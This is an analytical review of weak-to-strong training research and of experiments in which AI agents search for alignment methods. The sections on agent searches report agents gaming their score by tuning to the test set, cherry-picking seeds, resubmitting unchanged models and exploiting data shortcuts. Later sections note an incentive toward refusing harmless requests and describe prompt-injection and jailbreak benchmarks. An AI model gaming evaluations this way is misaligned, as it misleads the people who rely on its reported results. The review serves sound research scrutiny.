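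However, its gains were small, and three of the six were only 0.4 to 0.6 points. All 17 SciQ accuracies in the main comparison are exact tenths of a percent, which suggests single runs on 1,000 test questions, since an average over three runs would usually fall between tenths. The smallest differences could easily change sign with another seed.

The confidence loss and the product loss were much less predictable. With the GPT-2 supervisor, they gained 4.3 and 3.7 points on SciQ but lost 3.7 and 4.9 on BoolQ. The naive student was 78% accurate on SciQ and only 66% on BoolQ, so on BoolQ both losses reinforced many wrong answers. With the Qwen supervisor, the naive student reached 81% on BoolQ and both losses helped. The naive student's accuracy can't fully explain these results, because it was also 81% on CosmosQA, where the confidence loss made no difference.

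The vision-superalignment loss lowered scores by 3 to 4 points on every dataset with the GPT-2 supervisor. Jeon and colleagues had also found it weaker than the confidence loss in most of their settings, so two independent groups have evidence against using it outside the experiments that introduced it.

### A new method with extra true labels

The selective method beat naive finetuning by 2.5 to 5.4 points, a larger gain than any of the older losses achieved, but it also relied on true labels, which they did not use. Its classifier, which predicts whether the strong model knows the answer to a question, was trained on ARC, a set of science questions with true labels. If the classifier's estimate exceeds 0.8, the strong model trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label after graph smoothing, which moves the label slightly towards those of similar questions in the batch.

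Developers may well have true labels for some easier task, so using them is legitimate, but the comparison is uneven because the baselines received no ARC labels. The researchers' tests with parts of the method removed show how much this matters. The next table gives average gains over naive finetuning on the three datasets, with Qwen 1.8B as the supervisor.

| Method | True labels from ARC? | Average gain (points) |
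|---|---|---|
| Full selective method | Yes | 2.5 |
| Classifier trained alongside the student but not used to choose labels | Yes | 1.5 |
| Graph smoothing only | No | 1.1 |
| Product loss | No | 1.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon loss | No | 1.2 |
| Reverse KL | No | 1.1 |
| Confidence loss | No | 1.0 |
| Vision-superalignment loss | No | 0.4 |

More than half of the gain appears even when the classifier doesn't influence the labels. Without the ARC labels, the new method does about as well as the older losses. A fairer baseline would have trained on ARC as a side task and used the confidence loss or reverse KL for the weak labels.

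The choice of tasks also helped. The classifier trained on ARC had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.89 on the three datasets in the main comparison. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its AUC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers reported this figure in their analysis of the classifier but did not train students on GSM8K. If they had used that classifier there to determine when to rely on a student's own answers, there would have been no reason to expect the student to do better than under naive finetuning.

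### Strong-to-strong training on eight tasks

EleutherAI found that strong-to-strong training brought no consistent improvement, and Zhou and colleagues found that it made students worse. Zhou and colleagues trained each student on eight tasks together, including mathematics, planning and questions about time. Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters each supervised the next size up. Naive training worked about as well on all eight tasks at once as on each separately, so the basic weak-to-strong effect extends to students learning several skills together.

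Under strong-to-strong training, the fresh copy gave fewer correct answers than the student whose labels it had learned from. Combining the student's labels with the supervisor's worked better than using the student's alone, but worse than using only the supervisor's. This is surprising, since the student's labels were more accurate than the supervisor's. The fresh copy evidently lost more by learning from its own kind of model than it gained from having fewer wrong labels.

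Zhou and colleagues blame overconfidence. They note that students got some questions wrong that their supervisors had right, and argue that repeatedly training a model on its own answers narrows the range of its outputs. The first observation is weak evidence, because any two models with different errors will show it, however confident they are. A direct test would compare the students' stated probabilities with their accuracy before and after relabelling. The labels in this experiment were also generated answers without probabilities, so a low-confidence answer counted as much as a high-confidence one, and soft labels might have done less damage.

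The proposed alternative trains a reward model to recognise good labels by accepting answers on which the supervisor and student agree and rejecting the student's answers where they differ. The reward model then selects some of the supervisor's labels. With the 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor, this raised PGR from about 30% to about 50%, though a 7-billion-parameter student did about as well under naive training.

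A difference in training recipes may explain why this result seems to conflict with EleutherAI's failed attempts at filtering. Zhou and colleagues train the student on all the weak labels first and then on the selected ones. When they skipped the first stage, accuracy fell. EleutherAI's students were never trained on the discarded examples, so they may have lost useful data that the two-stage recipe keeps. Neither group ran the other's filter, and Zhou and colleagues did not compare theirs with the confidence loss.

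### Label refinement and its limits

Label refinement is meant to improve the weak labels before the strong model is fine-tuned on them. Researchers prompt the strong model with a question and several weakly labelled examples, have it write a new answer, and then fine-tune it on the new answers. In another version, the prompt also includes the weak answer to the question, and the model corrects it.

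In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) ask whether refinement can recover the strong model's full capabilities. They treat a language model as a mixture of hidden "concepts", such as different personas. The model infers from the prompt which concept fits and answers accordingly. They assume that aligning the strong model changes only how often it uses each concept, and that the weak model uses the right concepts but carries them out imperfectly.

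Under these assumptions, the distribution of refined answers is

q_refined(y | x) = Σₖ p(y | x, k) · q̂(k | x)

where p(y | x, k) is how the strong model answers question x under concept k, and q̂(k | x) is the weight it gives that concept after seeing the weak examples. Refined answers have the right distribution only if these weights are right, and the model usually leaves some weight on the wrong concepts.

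Suppose the strong model initially uses the desired persona 20% of the time, and each weak example is twice as likely under that persona as under the other. After five examples, the odds of the desired persona rise from 1:4 to 8:1, so 11% of refined answers still come from the wrong one. Training on a million such answers would teach the student to use the wrong persona 11% of the time, which is what Somerstep and colleagues mean by irreducible error.

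Longer prompts could reduce the share of wrong-persona answers, which falls to 0.4% with ten examples in this calculation. The problem is more serious if the weak answers are so poor that they resemble the wrong concept. If a small model tries to answer carefully but makes many mistakes, the strong model might treat its answers as those of a careless persona, and more examples would then make the refined answers worse.

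In this framework, a naively trained student sees the right concepts but also learns the weak model's flawed way of carrying them out, and more data of the same kind does not remove the flaws. This is consistent with the basic weak-to-strong effect, because a student can beat its supervisor without ever reaching the ceiling.

Somerstep and colleagues show that a third procedure can converge to the right answer as the data grows. It separates the concepts in the strong model's answers, then finds the ones that best match the weak data and uses the strong model's version of them. It works only if the concepts are distinct enough to separate and the weak answers resemble the correct concept more than any other. The researchers describe the procedure as idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

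The researchers trained GPT-4o mini to adopt a persona, using answers written by four smaller models. Naive training made its answers less accurate. Refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the persona incompletely. In the third method, the researchers sorted GPT-4o mini's own answers into clusters and trained it on the cluster closest to the smaller models' answers. This transferred the persona without lowering accuracy.

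These results match the theory, but the researchers built the task around one desirable and one undesirable persona, as the theory assumes. Ordinary questions may not divide so neatly. The researchers also tested GSM8K, where GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from the weak answers under naive training. Refinement did better, but fell short of training on answers from a more capable model. That shortfall supports the claim that refinement leaves room for improvement, although it can't show that leftover weight on wrong concepts is the cause.

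### How far to trust a competitor's baseline

A research group that proposes a new method has more reason to tune it than its rivals. Comparisons are also biased because researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to the old ones. Suppose two methods are equally good, each method's score has a standard deviation of 1 point, and researchers publish only when the new one is ahead. The old method will then appear 1.1 points worse on average in published papers, even if everyone runs it properly.

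This bias has much less effect on comparisons between an old method and naive finetuning. The new method has to beat both, so a paper is more likely to be published when both happened to do badly, and much of the bias cancels when they are compared with each other. The differences in the first table are therefore more trustworthy than the same papers' claims to have beaten the older methods. Poor tuning can still make an old method look worse than it is, so when a competing paper reports how an old method did against naive finetuning, a gain is stronger evidence than a loss.

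These papers do report unfavourable results, but often in less prominent places. Yao and colleagues put the Pythia result, 7 wins out of 12, in an appendix, and in the main text they describe the trends as similar to those on GPT-2. The ImageNet results, where reverse cross-entropy loses by a wide margin, are also in an appendix. Someone who read only the abstracts would conclude that reverse losses work almost everywhere.

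The papers also cover few student models, and a student's pretraining affects even the naive baseline. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested naive training on CAI-Harmless and HH-RLHF, using 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B and 317 of OLMo 7B as students, with five seeds for each. Students from early in pretraining failed to beat their supervisors. Later ones succeeded, but their accuracy kept fluctuating between checkpoints after it had stopped rising. Repeating a run with new seeds doesn't capture this variation, because every run starts from the same checkpoint. A method that gains half a point on one student could therefore have small error bars and still show no gain on a slightly earlier checkpoint of that student.

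## AI agents searching for a better method on one dataset

Researchers so far have usually tried a few variants of a method and published the ones that worked. In 2026, Wen and colleagues had nine AI agents spend five days revising training methods to raise a single score, the PGR on one chat-preference task. The best PGR rose from 0.23 to 0.97. When the researchers tried methods the agents had found on other tasks and on a production model, the results ranged from nearly as good to harmful.

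### Nine agents and one score

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer model with eight times as many parameters. The researchers chose this pair because the performance gap was substantial, the supervisor did better than guessing, and each finetuning run took less than two hours. The gap is the denominator of PGR, so the high PGRs are unlikely to be the result of dividing by a small number.

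In the chat-preference task, a model reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one. Before the agents started, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods:

- naive finetuning
- finetuning only on the labels the supervisor is most confident about
- unsupervised elicitation, which builds on the student's zero-shot predictions (its answers before any training on the task)
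- critic training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge

The best of these had a PGR of 0.23.

Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own isolated workspace and the code for these baselines. It could propose a method, write the training code, finetune models and send predictions to a remote server, which held the true labels and returned a PGR. The agents also shared findings on a forum and could download each other's code. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after about 800 combined hours of work, which cost roughly $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

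Each agent also started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. For example, Anthropic told one to use interpretability tools and another to reweight the training data. A second team of nine agents got no suggestions and soon settled on a few similar ideas, mostly self-training. Its best PGR was almost three times the human-tuned baseline, or a little under 0.7. There was only one team of each kind, so part of the difference could be chance.

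The jump from 0.23 to 0.97 is weak evidence of how agents compare with people. The two researchers tuned four published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Even if both researchers worked ten hours a day, they would have spent 140 hours on the task, while the agents spent 800. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call this a "bounded human comparison" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In their own experiments, they gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents' success with weak-to-strong training may therefore depend heavily on having a score to raise.

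Wen and colleagues also allowed a wider range of methods than OpenAI's original experiment did. The confidence loss and similar methods change how the student trains on weak labels. Some of the agents' methods collect the strong model's answers before any training and use them to correct the weak labels. This is a legitimate way to elicit a model's existing knowledge, but it makes the PGR depend on how good those initial answers are.

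### Five of the methods

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, but not the one that got the best score, 0.97. Readers can therefore see what kinds of ideas the search produced but can't tell how it reached that score.

| Method | How it works | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | Uses a probe, fitted without labels, to decide which weak labels to trust. After a short round of training, adjusts the student's weights in random directions that make its answers more confident and less dependent on the order of the replies. Averages 16 students. | 0.93 |
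| EM posterior | Estimates the true labels from the weak labels and the strong model's own opinions | 0.78 |
| Overlap Density | Trains only on the half of the data whose weak labels best fit the strong model's activations | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Trains on the half of the data where the supervisor is most confident, then on all of it at half the learning rate | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Measures how much the loss on each example falls during a trial run, then moves the labels with the smallest drops towards 0.5 | 0.62 |

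The top row's score is harder to interpret because the method averages 16 students. Averaging several models usually improves accuracy whatever labels they trained on, so it would probably raise the ceiling too. Suppose the supervisor has 60% accuracy, a single student 76% and a single ceiling model 80%, for a PGR of 0.8. If averaging adds 2 points to both the student and the ceiling, the PGR is 0.82 against the new ceiling but 0.9 against the old one. When OpenAI tested generative finetuning, it avoided this problem by giving the ceiling model the same extra step. If the agents' ceiling was a single model, some of the 0.93 comes from averaging rather than from weak supervision.

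### How EM posterior corrects weak labels

EM posterior treats the true label as unknown and estimates it from two imperfect sources, the supervisor and the untrained strong model. EM stands for expectation–maximisation, a procedure that alternates between estimating hidden values and refitting the model behind the estimates. The method has five steps:

1. The strong model chooses between replies A and B under several wordings of the question, with the replies in both orders. Three wordings and two orders give six margins, each equal to log *p*(A) − log *p*(B). Their average is the strong model's opinion, and a wide spread suggests that the opinion is unreliable.
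2. The method estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of examples. The error rates can vary with the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, the spread, and whether the two models agree.
3. Bayes' rule combines the weak label with the strong model's opinion into a new probability for each answer.
4. The student trains on these probabilities, after an adjustment that sharpens the confident ones and softens the uncertain ones.
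5. The trained student's predictions help to re-estimate the supervisor's error rates. The method then recalculates the labels and trains again, for two rounds in all.

Step 2 may seem impossible without true labels to count errors against. The method gets around this by choosing the error rates that make the supervisor's actual labels most probable. If the strong model puts the probability that A is better at π, the probability that the supervisor picks A is

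P(supervisor picks A) = π · *r* + (1 − π) · *e*

where *r* is how often the supervisor picks A when A is better, and *e* is how often it picks A when B is better. The strong model's opinions thus serve as a rough answer key. This works badly if both models make the same mistakes, because the supervisor then appears more reliable than it is.

When the supervisor picks B, Bayes' rule gives

P(A is better) = π(1 − *r*) / [π(1 − *r*) + (1 − π)(1 − *e*)]

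Suppose the strong model assigns A a probability of π = 0.7 and the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is fairly reliable on this kind of example, with *r* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.3, the probability of A falls to 0.40 and the new label is B. If the supervisor is close to guessing, with *r* = 0.55 and *e* = 0.45, the probability of A falls only to 0.66 and the new label is A.

The method can correct weak labels only where the strong model rates one answer as more likely than the other. At π = 0.5, the formula keeps the weak supervisor's answer whenever the supervisor does better than guessing. With *r* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.3, it gives B a probability of 0.78, which softens the weak label of B but doesn't change the answer.

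### How Overlap Density chooses examples

Overlap Density, which Wen and colleagues single out as an "alien" idea, matches earlier human work in both its name and the thinking behind it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) defined overlap density as the share of examples that contain both an easy pattern, which either model can use, and a hard pattern, which only the strong model can use. Suppose a chatbot's reply is both rude and factually wrong. A weak supervisor that detects only rudeness will still label it correctly, and a strong student that also detects the factual error can learn that such errors count against a reply. The student can then judge polite but false replies, which the supervisor gets wrong.

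Shin and colleagues also proposed an algorithm for finding these examples. They assume that examples with low supervisor confidence contain only hard patterns, and the algorithm selects the remaining examples whose features are most similar to those of the hard ones. They used the result to choose which of several data sources to collect more examples from.

The agents' method works differently. It takes a vector of activations for each example from one layer of the untrained strong model and calculates four scores:

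- **Predictability.** A logistic regression predicts the weak label from the vector. The method fits it on part of the data and applies it to the rest, so no example influences its own prediction. The score is high if the prediction matches the weak label.
- **Agreement with neighbours.** This is the share of the most similar examples that have the same weak label.
- **Density.** An example scores higher if its neighbours are close, which favours typical examples over unusual ones.
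- **Moderate confidence.** The score peaks where the supervisor gives its preferred answer a probability of about 0.89. The reasoning is that very confident labels may come from a shortcut and very uncertain ones are mostly noise.

The method puts the four scores on a common scale, adds them with adjustable weights and keeps the top half of the data, balanced between the two answers. The student then trains on those examples with their weak labels. The central step in Shin and colleagues' algorithm is to measure similarity to examples the supervisor found hard, and none of the four scores measures this. The agents' method is closer to the probe filters that EleutherAI had tried without success.

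### Why a similar filter failed on 21 datasets

EleutherAI's filters also dropped examples whose weak labels did not fit the strong model's activations, but the two experiments differ in many ways:

| | EleutherAI's filters | Overlap Density |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 21 language datasets | One chat-preference task |
| Student | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
| Data removed | Usually 10% | 50% |
| What decides | Disagreement with a single probe, or TopoFilter | Four scores combined |
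| Probe predictions | On the examples used to fit the probe | On examples left out of the fitting |
| Training loss | Confidence loss | Finetuning on the weak labels |
| Metric | ROC AUC | Accuracy |
| Feedback during development | Weak validation labels decided when to stop training | Agents could request test scores without limit |

Another difference could be the accuracy of the weak labels. In OpenAI's experiments, keeping only the most confident labels helped when labels were about 60% accurate but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. A half-billion-parameter model may judge chat replies so poorly that heavy filtering helps, while the same filter would discard too much useful data on an easier task.

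Removing data can't be the whole explanation, though. Finetuning on only the most confident labels was one of the four methods the researchers tuned by hand, so it scored at most 0.23 on the same task. The MDL curriculum also ranks examples only by the supervisor's confidence, yet it scored 0.68. One difference is that it then trains on the rest of the data. Zhou, Shen and Cheng also got better results from a two-stage recipe that used all the data, though in the opposite order. But the agents had far more time to tune their methods and could check each change against the test set, which may explain some of the difference between 0.23 and 0.68. Overlap Density had the same advantage.

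The comparison does not show which result is typical. EleutherAI's probe experiments occasionally beat the normal student on a dataset, so a filter that usually fails could still do well on one task. But EleutherAI never combined the four scores or removed half the data, so its failures may not apply to Overlap Density. Wen and colleagues did not include the method in their transfer tests, so its only score is from the task where an agent developed it. Testing it on EleutherAI's 21 datasets with all settings fixed in advance would be much more informative.

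### Why the test score became a validation score

The researchers did not give the agents the true labels, but the agents received a PGR for every submission and could submit as often as they liked. The agents could therefore use the test set as a validation set. If an agent tries two versions of a method and keeps the one with the higher PGR, that version may be better in general, or it may just suit these test questions. After many such choices, the best score includes an unknown amount of luck. Wen and colleagues report an extreme case in which an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best and used it to train the next generation.

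Limiting the number of submissions suppressed this behaviour only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents chose their submissions more carefully. They also found other ways to inflate their scores, none of which the researchers had predicted, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

Wen and colleagues also tracked the complexity of the agents' methods, because a method that combines many tricks is more likely to fit only one dataset. Complexity rose along with PGR at first, then levelled off while PGR kept rising. This is mildly reassuring, but an agent can also fit a method to the test questions by adjusting the method's settings, which adds no complexity.

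Each task also had a second test split drawn from a different distribution, which should in principle expose methods that work only on familiar data. In the mathematics and code tasks, the model judges whether a proposed solution is correct.

| Task | Training data and ordinary test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
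| Mathematics | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the AIME 2024 and 2025 competitions |
| Code | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

On mathematics and code, some high-scoring methods exploited accidental patterns in the data, and these methods also did well on the out-of-distribution split. This is probably because the two splits contain different problems but the researchers built the examples in much the same way. If, for example, their way of collecting solutions made correct ones shorter than incorrect ones, a student that preferred short solutions would do well on both easy and hard problems. The researchers had removed one such pattern from the code task by balancing correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, but they could only remove patterns they had thought of.

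The chat task's out-of-distribution split comes from separately published datasets, so it should share fewer accidental patterns with the training data. But the agents' scores also covered that split, so it was not an independent check. Wen and colleagues recommend testing agent-found methods on entirely new datasets. They also suggest searching on several datasets at once. Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner took a related approach to other alignment problems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026).

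### Transfer to mathematics and code

Wen and colleagues kept the mathematics and code tasks out of the main search because the agents had found so many shortcuts in them. They then used both tasks to re-test two methods that the agents had developed on chat preferences. For these re-tests, the researchers could retune hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, but could not add or remove any component.

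The method that scored 0.97 on chat preferences reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the best human-tuned method's score on code. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics, but Anthropic reported that it worsened results on code. It relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics.

The 0.94 on mathematics is the best evidence that the search found something useful beyond its own test set, because a method that had only got lucky on the chat questions would have no advantage there. The drop to 0.47 on code shows that the gain can halve from one task to another. With only these two results, which are far apart, it is hard to predict how well the method would work on a new task.

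These tests changed the dataset but kept the same two Qwen models, so they can't show whether the methods depend on that pair. Allowing retuning also made the tests easier to pass. If the researchers used true labels to choose the new settings, they relied on information that a real weak supervisor could not provide, much as OpenAI did when it used true labels to decide when to stop training in its experiments. The human-tuned baselines may have been tuned with true labels too, so this would affect the absolute PGRs more than the comparison between the methods and the baselines.

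### Transfer to Claude Sonnet 4

In a further test, Wen and colleagues changed the student, the data and the training system together, applying EM posterior to Claude Sonnet 4 with helpfulness preferences and Anthropic's production training infrastructure. The best configuration they tried gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which was within the noise. The typical gain may be smaller, since this was the best result. They give no PGR for this test, so the gain can't be compared directly with the PGR of 0.78 that the method scored on the Qwen pair.

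According to the technical account, the method tested on the production model was EM posterior, which scored 0.78, well below the top score of 0.97. Some press accounts misreport this. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes it as the winning method, probably because Anthropic's own announcement refers to the agents' "most effective method". The researchers reported no production test of the top-scoring method, so the null result doesn't show that the best method fails on a production model.

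Wen and colleagues trace the failure to the first step of EM posterior. They asked Sonnet 4 to choose between two replies with a single letter, A or B, and the resulting margins were too small to correct many labels. As a result, π in the formula above was often close to 0.5, where the method does little more than soften the supervisor's labels.

They suspect an elicitation failure, in which Sonnet 4 knew more about which reply was better than its one-letter answers showed. They had not tried letting the model reason before it answered, or using the probabilities it gives to longer continuations. Their explanation is plausible, since a one-letter answer leaves no room to work through the strengths of two long replies, but it is untested. The preferences in production data may also be harder to predict, in which case better elicitation would help less.

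The failures on code and on Sonnet 4 have a similar cause. Both methods relied on the strong model's answers from before training, which were too poor or too uncertain. Developers could check for this before training by comparing the strong model's answers with a small set of trusted labels. If the answers are little better than guessing, a method like EM posterior can add almost nothing to the weak labels.

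Even a method that does not depend on zero-shot answers may not carry over to larger models. A search on small models can also miss methods that would work on larger ones. The agents' ideas involving reinforcement learning or in-context learning, where a model learns from examples in its prompt, mostly failed on the small Qwen models, but Wen and colleagues think such ideas might work on more capable models.

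### Independent re-runs

Wen and colleagues released their code, datasets and baselines, but no outside group appears to have published a re-run. Kirgis and colleagues cite the result without repeating the experiment. A mid-2026 third-party summary of the code repository, SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, lists no new issues or proposed changes in the previous 30 days. This is only weak evidence of inactivity, since people can run public code without reporting it.

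Repeating the whole search would show whether agents reliably reach a PGR near 0.97, but it could cost another $18,000. Re-testing Overlap Density or the MDL curriculum requires no agents, and a single finetuning run on the original models takes less than two hours. An outside group could therefore test either method on dozens of datasets, with several seeds each, for far less than the original search cost.

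A group repeating the search would need to keep the agents from reading the true labels. According to SourcePulse, the simplest way to run the released code on a local machine may not isolate the agents well enough to prevent this, so a high PGR from such a run would be hard to interpret.

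## Searching on one benchmark compared with searching on several

Wen and colleagues scored their agents on a single chat-preference task, and the winning methods transferred unevenly. In a later Anthropic experiment, Yueh-Han and colleagues varied how many benchmarks counted towards their agents' score, to test whether searching on several makes the results more general. Their agents looked for ways to train small language models out of bad behaviour, such as deception or compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The experiment did not study weak-to-strong training.

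The revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops "reliably" from the title and now states that the methods "largely" preserve the models' general abilities.

The researchers chose ten alignment failures and matched each with an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that clearly showed it. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and tried between 44 and 221 methods. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU and could not use benchmark data or copy answers from a larger model. The agents knew the names of the scored benchmarks and received a result for each, but never saw the test questions.

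### A score that requires every benchmark to improve

For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method closed. They call this gap the headroom:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This measure resembles PGR but uses a perfect score in place of the strong ceiling, so measurement error in a ceiling model can't distort it. The researchers used only benchmarks where the untrained model scored below 0.9, to avoid very small denominators.

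Each failure had three to five scored benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the closed fractions. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of their product. If a method fails to improve any one of them, its overall score is zero. An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from the ordinary arithmetic mean:

| Method | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
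|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 60% | 1% | 50% | 18% |

An agent trying to raise the arithmetic mean would keep method A, which does nothing for the third benchmark. It would keep method B if it were trying to raise the geometric mean instead.

Method C shows that the geometric mean is very sensitive to noise near the baseline. The benchmarks had about 200 test examples on average. If the untrained model gets half of them right, 1% of the headroom is a single question, so one lucky answer could raise a method's score from 0% to 18%. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by luck. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure.

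Because the overall score is a geometric mean, improving the weakest benchmark also raises it the most. On sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's mistaken opinion, the winning method closed 67.7% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33.3% on another. Its overall score was 26.4%, which implies that it closed less than 10% on the third. Doubling that smallest fraction would raise the overall score by 26%, while raising the largest from 67.7% to 100% would raise it by only 14%.

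### Searches scored on one benchmark

To check whether the extra benchmarks mattered, Yueh-Han and colleagues had one team of agents work on prompt injection with a single scored benchmark. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in material the model is processing, such as a web page, and the model follows it. The researchers then tested the team's winning method on three benchmarks that had not counted towards its score.

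| Benchmark | Did it count towards the score? | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | Yes | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | No | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | No | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | No | 69.4% |

On the extraction part of Tensor Trust, the trained model was more vulnerable than the untrained one. In the main experiment, a search scored on the first three benchmarks together found a method that closed a geometric mean of 79% of the headroom. Since a method can't close more than 100% of the headroom on any benchmark, this one must have closed at least 49% on each of the three. The search on several benchmarks therefore produced a much better result on Tensor Trust.

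This is not yet evidence of better generalisation, because Tensor Trust counted towards the score in the main experiment. A fair comparison needs a benchmark that neither search was scored on, and InjecAgent is the only one here. The single-benchmark winner did very well on it. InjecAgent was the main experiment's held-out test for prompt injection, so the single-benchmark winner would have passed that test too. The text discusses the two failures, but the InjecAgent result appears only in a chart.

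The pattern may arise because the method mainly protects against one type of attack. Open Prompt Injection and InjecAgent both place the malicious instruction inside data the model is working on, whereas the Tensor Trust attacks come from an online game in which players try to break through a model's defences.

The researchers repeated the experiment with jailbreaks on a larger scale. Three teams of eight agents worked on the same model, Phi-4-mini, but each team was scored on a different benchmark. Together they trained and scored 453 methods.

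| Scored benchmark | Headroom closed by the median agent's best method |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

Each team's winning method was then tested on three other measures. For all three teams, the average change in raw score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was within 0.03 of zero. With a baseline of 0.5, a change of 0.03 would be 6% of the headroom, far below what the agents achieved on their own benchmarks.

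For each team, one of the three measures rose and two fell, so the average change is smaller than some of the individual changes. According to the web version of the paper, one of the three is the share of harmless prompts that the model answers, which checks whether it refuses too much. A model that refused more often could gain on a jailbreak benchmark and lose on this check, and the two changes would partly cancel. But this can't explain the whole result, because only one measure rose for each team, so at least one of the two unseen jailbreak benchmarks must have got worse.

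In these searches, the researchers rejected any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Without this check, the agents would have had a strong incentive to produce models that refuse almost everything, because the rejected methods scored higher. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the headroom and the accepted ones 28.6%. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. One rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum was 58%.

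The jailbreak results are better evidence than the prompt-injection result because they cover three benchmarks and many more agents. But only four teams searched on a single benchmark, across two failures, and search results can vary considerably. When the researchers repeated the sycophancy search with parts of the agents' tools removed, the best scores ranged from 17.1% to 29.4%, and they report that scores varied more between repeat runs under the same conditions than between conditions. Another prompt-injection team might have found a method that transferred to Tensor Trust, or one that failed on InjecAgent.

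### Searches scored on several benchmarks

In the main experiment, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark for all ten failures. For each failure, the researchers also applied a leading method to a larger model, and the improvement persisted.

| Failure | Headroom closed on scored benchmarks | Held-out benchmark | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | MACHIAVELLI, reward against ethics | Qwen, 2 times larger |
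| Deception | 82% | DeceptionBench | Gemma, 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | 79% | InjecAgent | Qwen, 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | StrongREJECT | Phi to Olmo, 1.8 times |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with new occupations | Olmo to Phi, 2 times |
| Privacy violation | 57% | PrivaCI-Bench, European data-protection law | Phi, 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | 41% | MACHIAVELLI, unseen games | Llama to Phi, 4.7 times |
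| Hallucination | 40% | SummEdits | Llama, 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | SciQ | Olmo to Phi, 2 times |
| Sycophancy | 26% | SYCON-Bench | Qwen, 2 times |

If a method were as likely to lower a held-out score as to raise it, ten improvements out of ten would happen about once in 1,000 times, so the gains are very unlikely to be chance alone. Four of the larger models also came from a different model family, which is a harder test than the mathematics and code re-tests of the weak-to-strong methods, where the models stayed the same. Repeating the search also seems to give similar results, at least for deception, where Anthropic reports an average of 85% over several runs, close to the 82% in the table.

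However, beating an untrained model is a fairly weak test. The closest equivalent here to the naive-finetuning baseline is a set of ideas from 28 human safety researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the humans worked on. But the comparison used the scored benchmarks, and the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

Some of the held-out tests are also closely related to the scored ones. For power seeking, the agents were scored on some text-adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, and the held-out test used other games from the same benchmark. For privacy, both the scored and held-out questions included parts of PrivaCI-Bench. Success on these tests shows that a method works on new scenarios, but it is weaker evidence that the method would work on a benchmark that other people built differently.

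The researchers also required every held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the scored ones. For instance, they distinguish a model that lies under pressure from one that lies because it was told to. They looked only at lying under pressure, so the deception result is weak evidence about lying on instruction.

The larger-model results are slightly less independent than they look because the researchers chose which leading method to carry forward by its held-out score, then tested it on the larger model with the same held-out benchmark. They did not make this choice using Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios and tries to provoke bad behaviour from another. In this audit, the chosen methods beat the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length, so the Petri results are the cleanest evidence that the improvements were general.

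The number of benchmarks may matter less than how different they are. All three tests used for scoring on deception came from one benchmark, MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, but they covered different situations, such as answering a factual question and continuing a text. The resulting method still improved results on DeceptionBench and in the Petri audit. Scoring on three similar tests could presumably fail in the same way as scoring on one.

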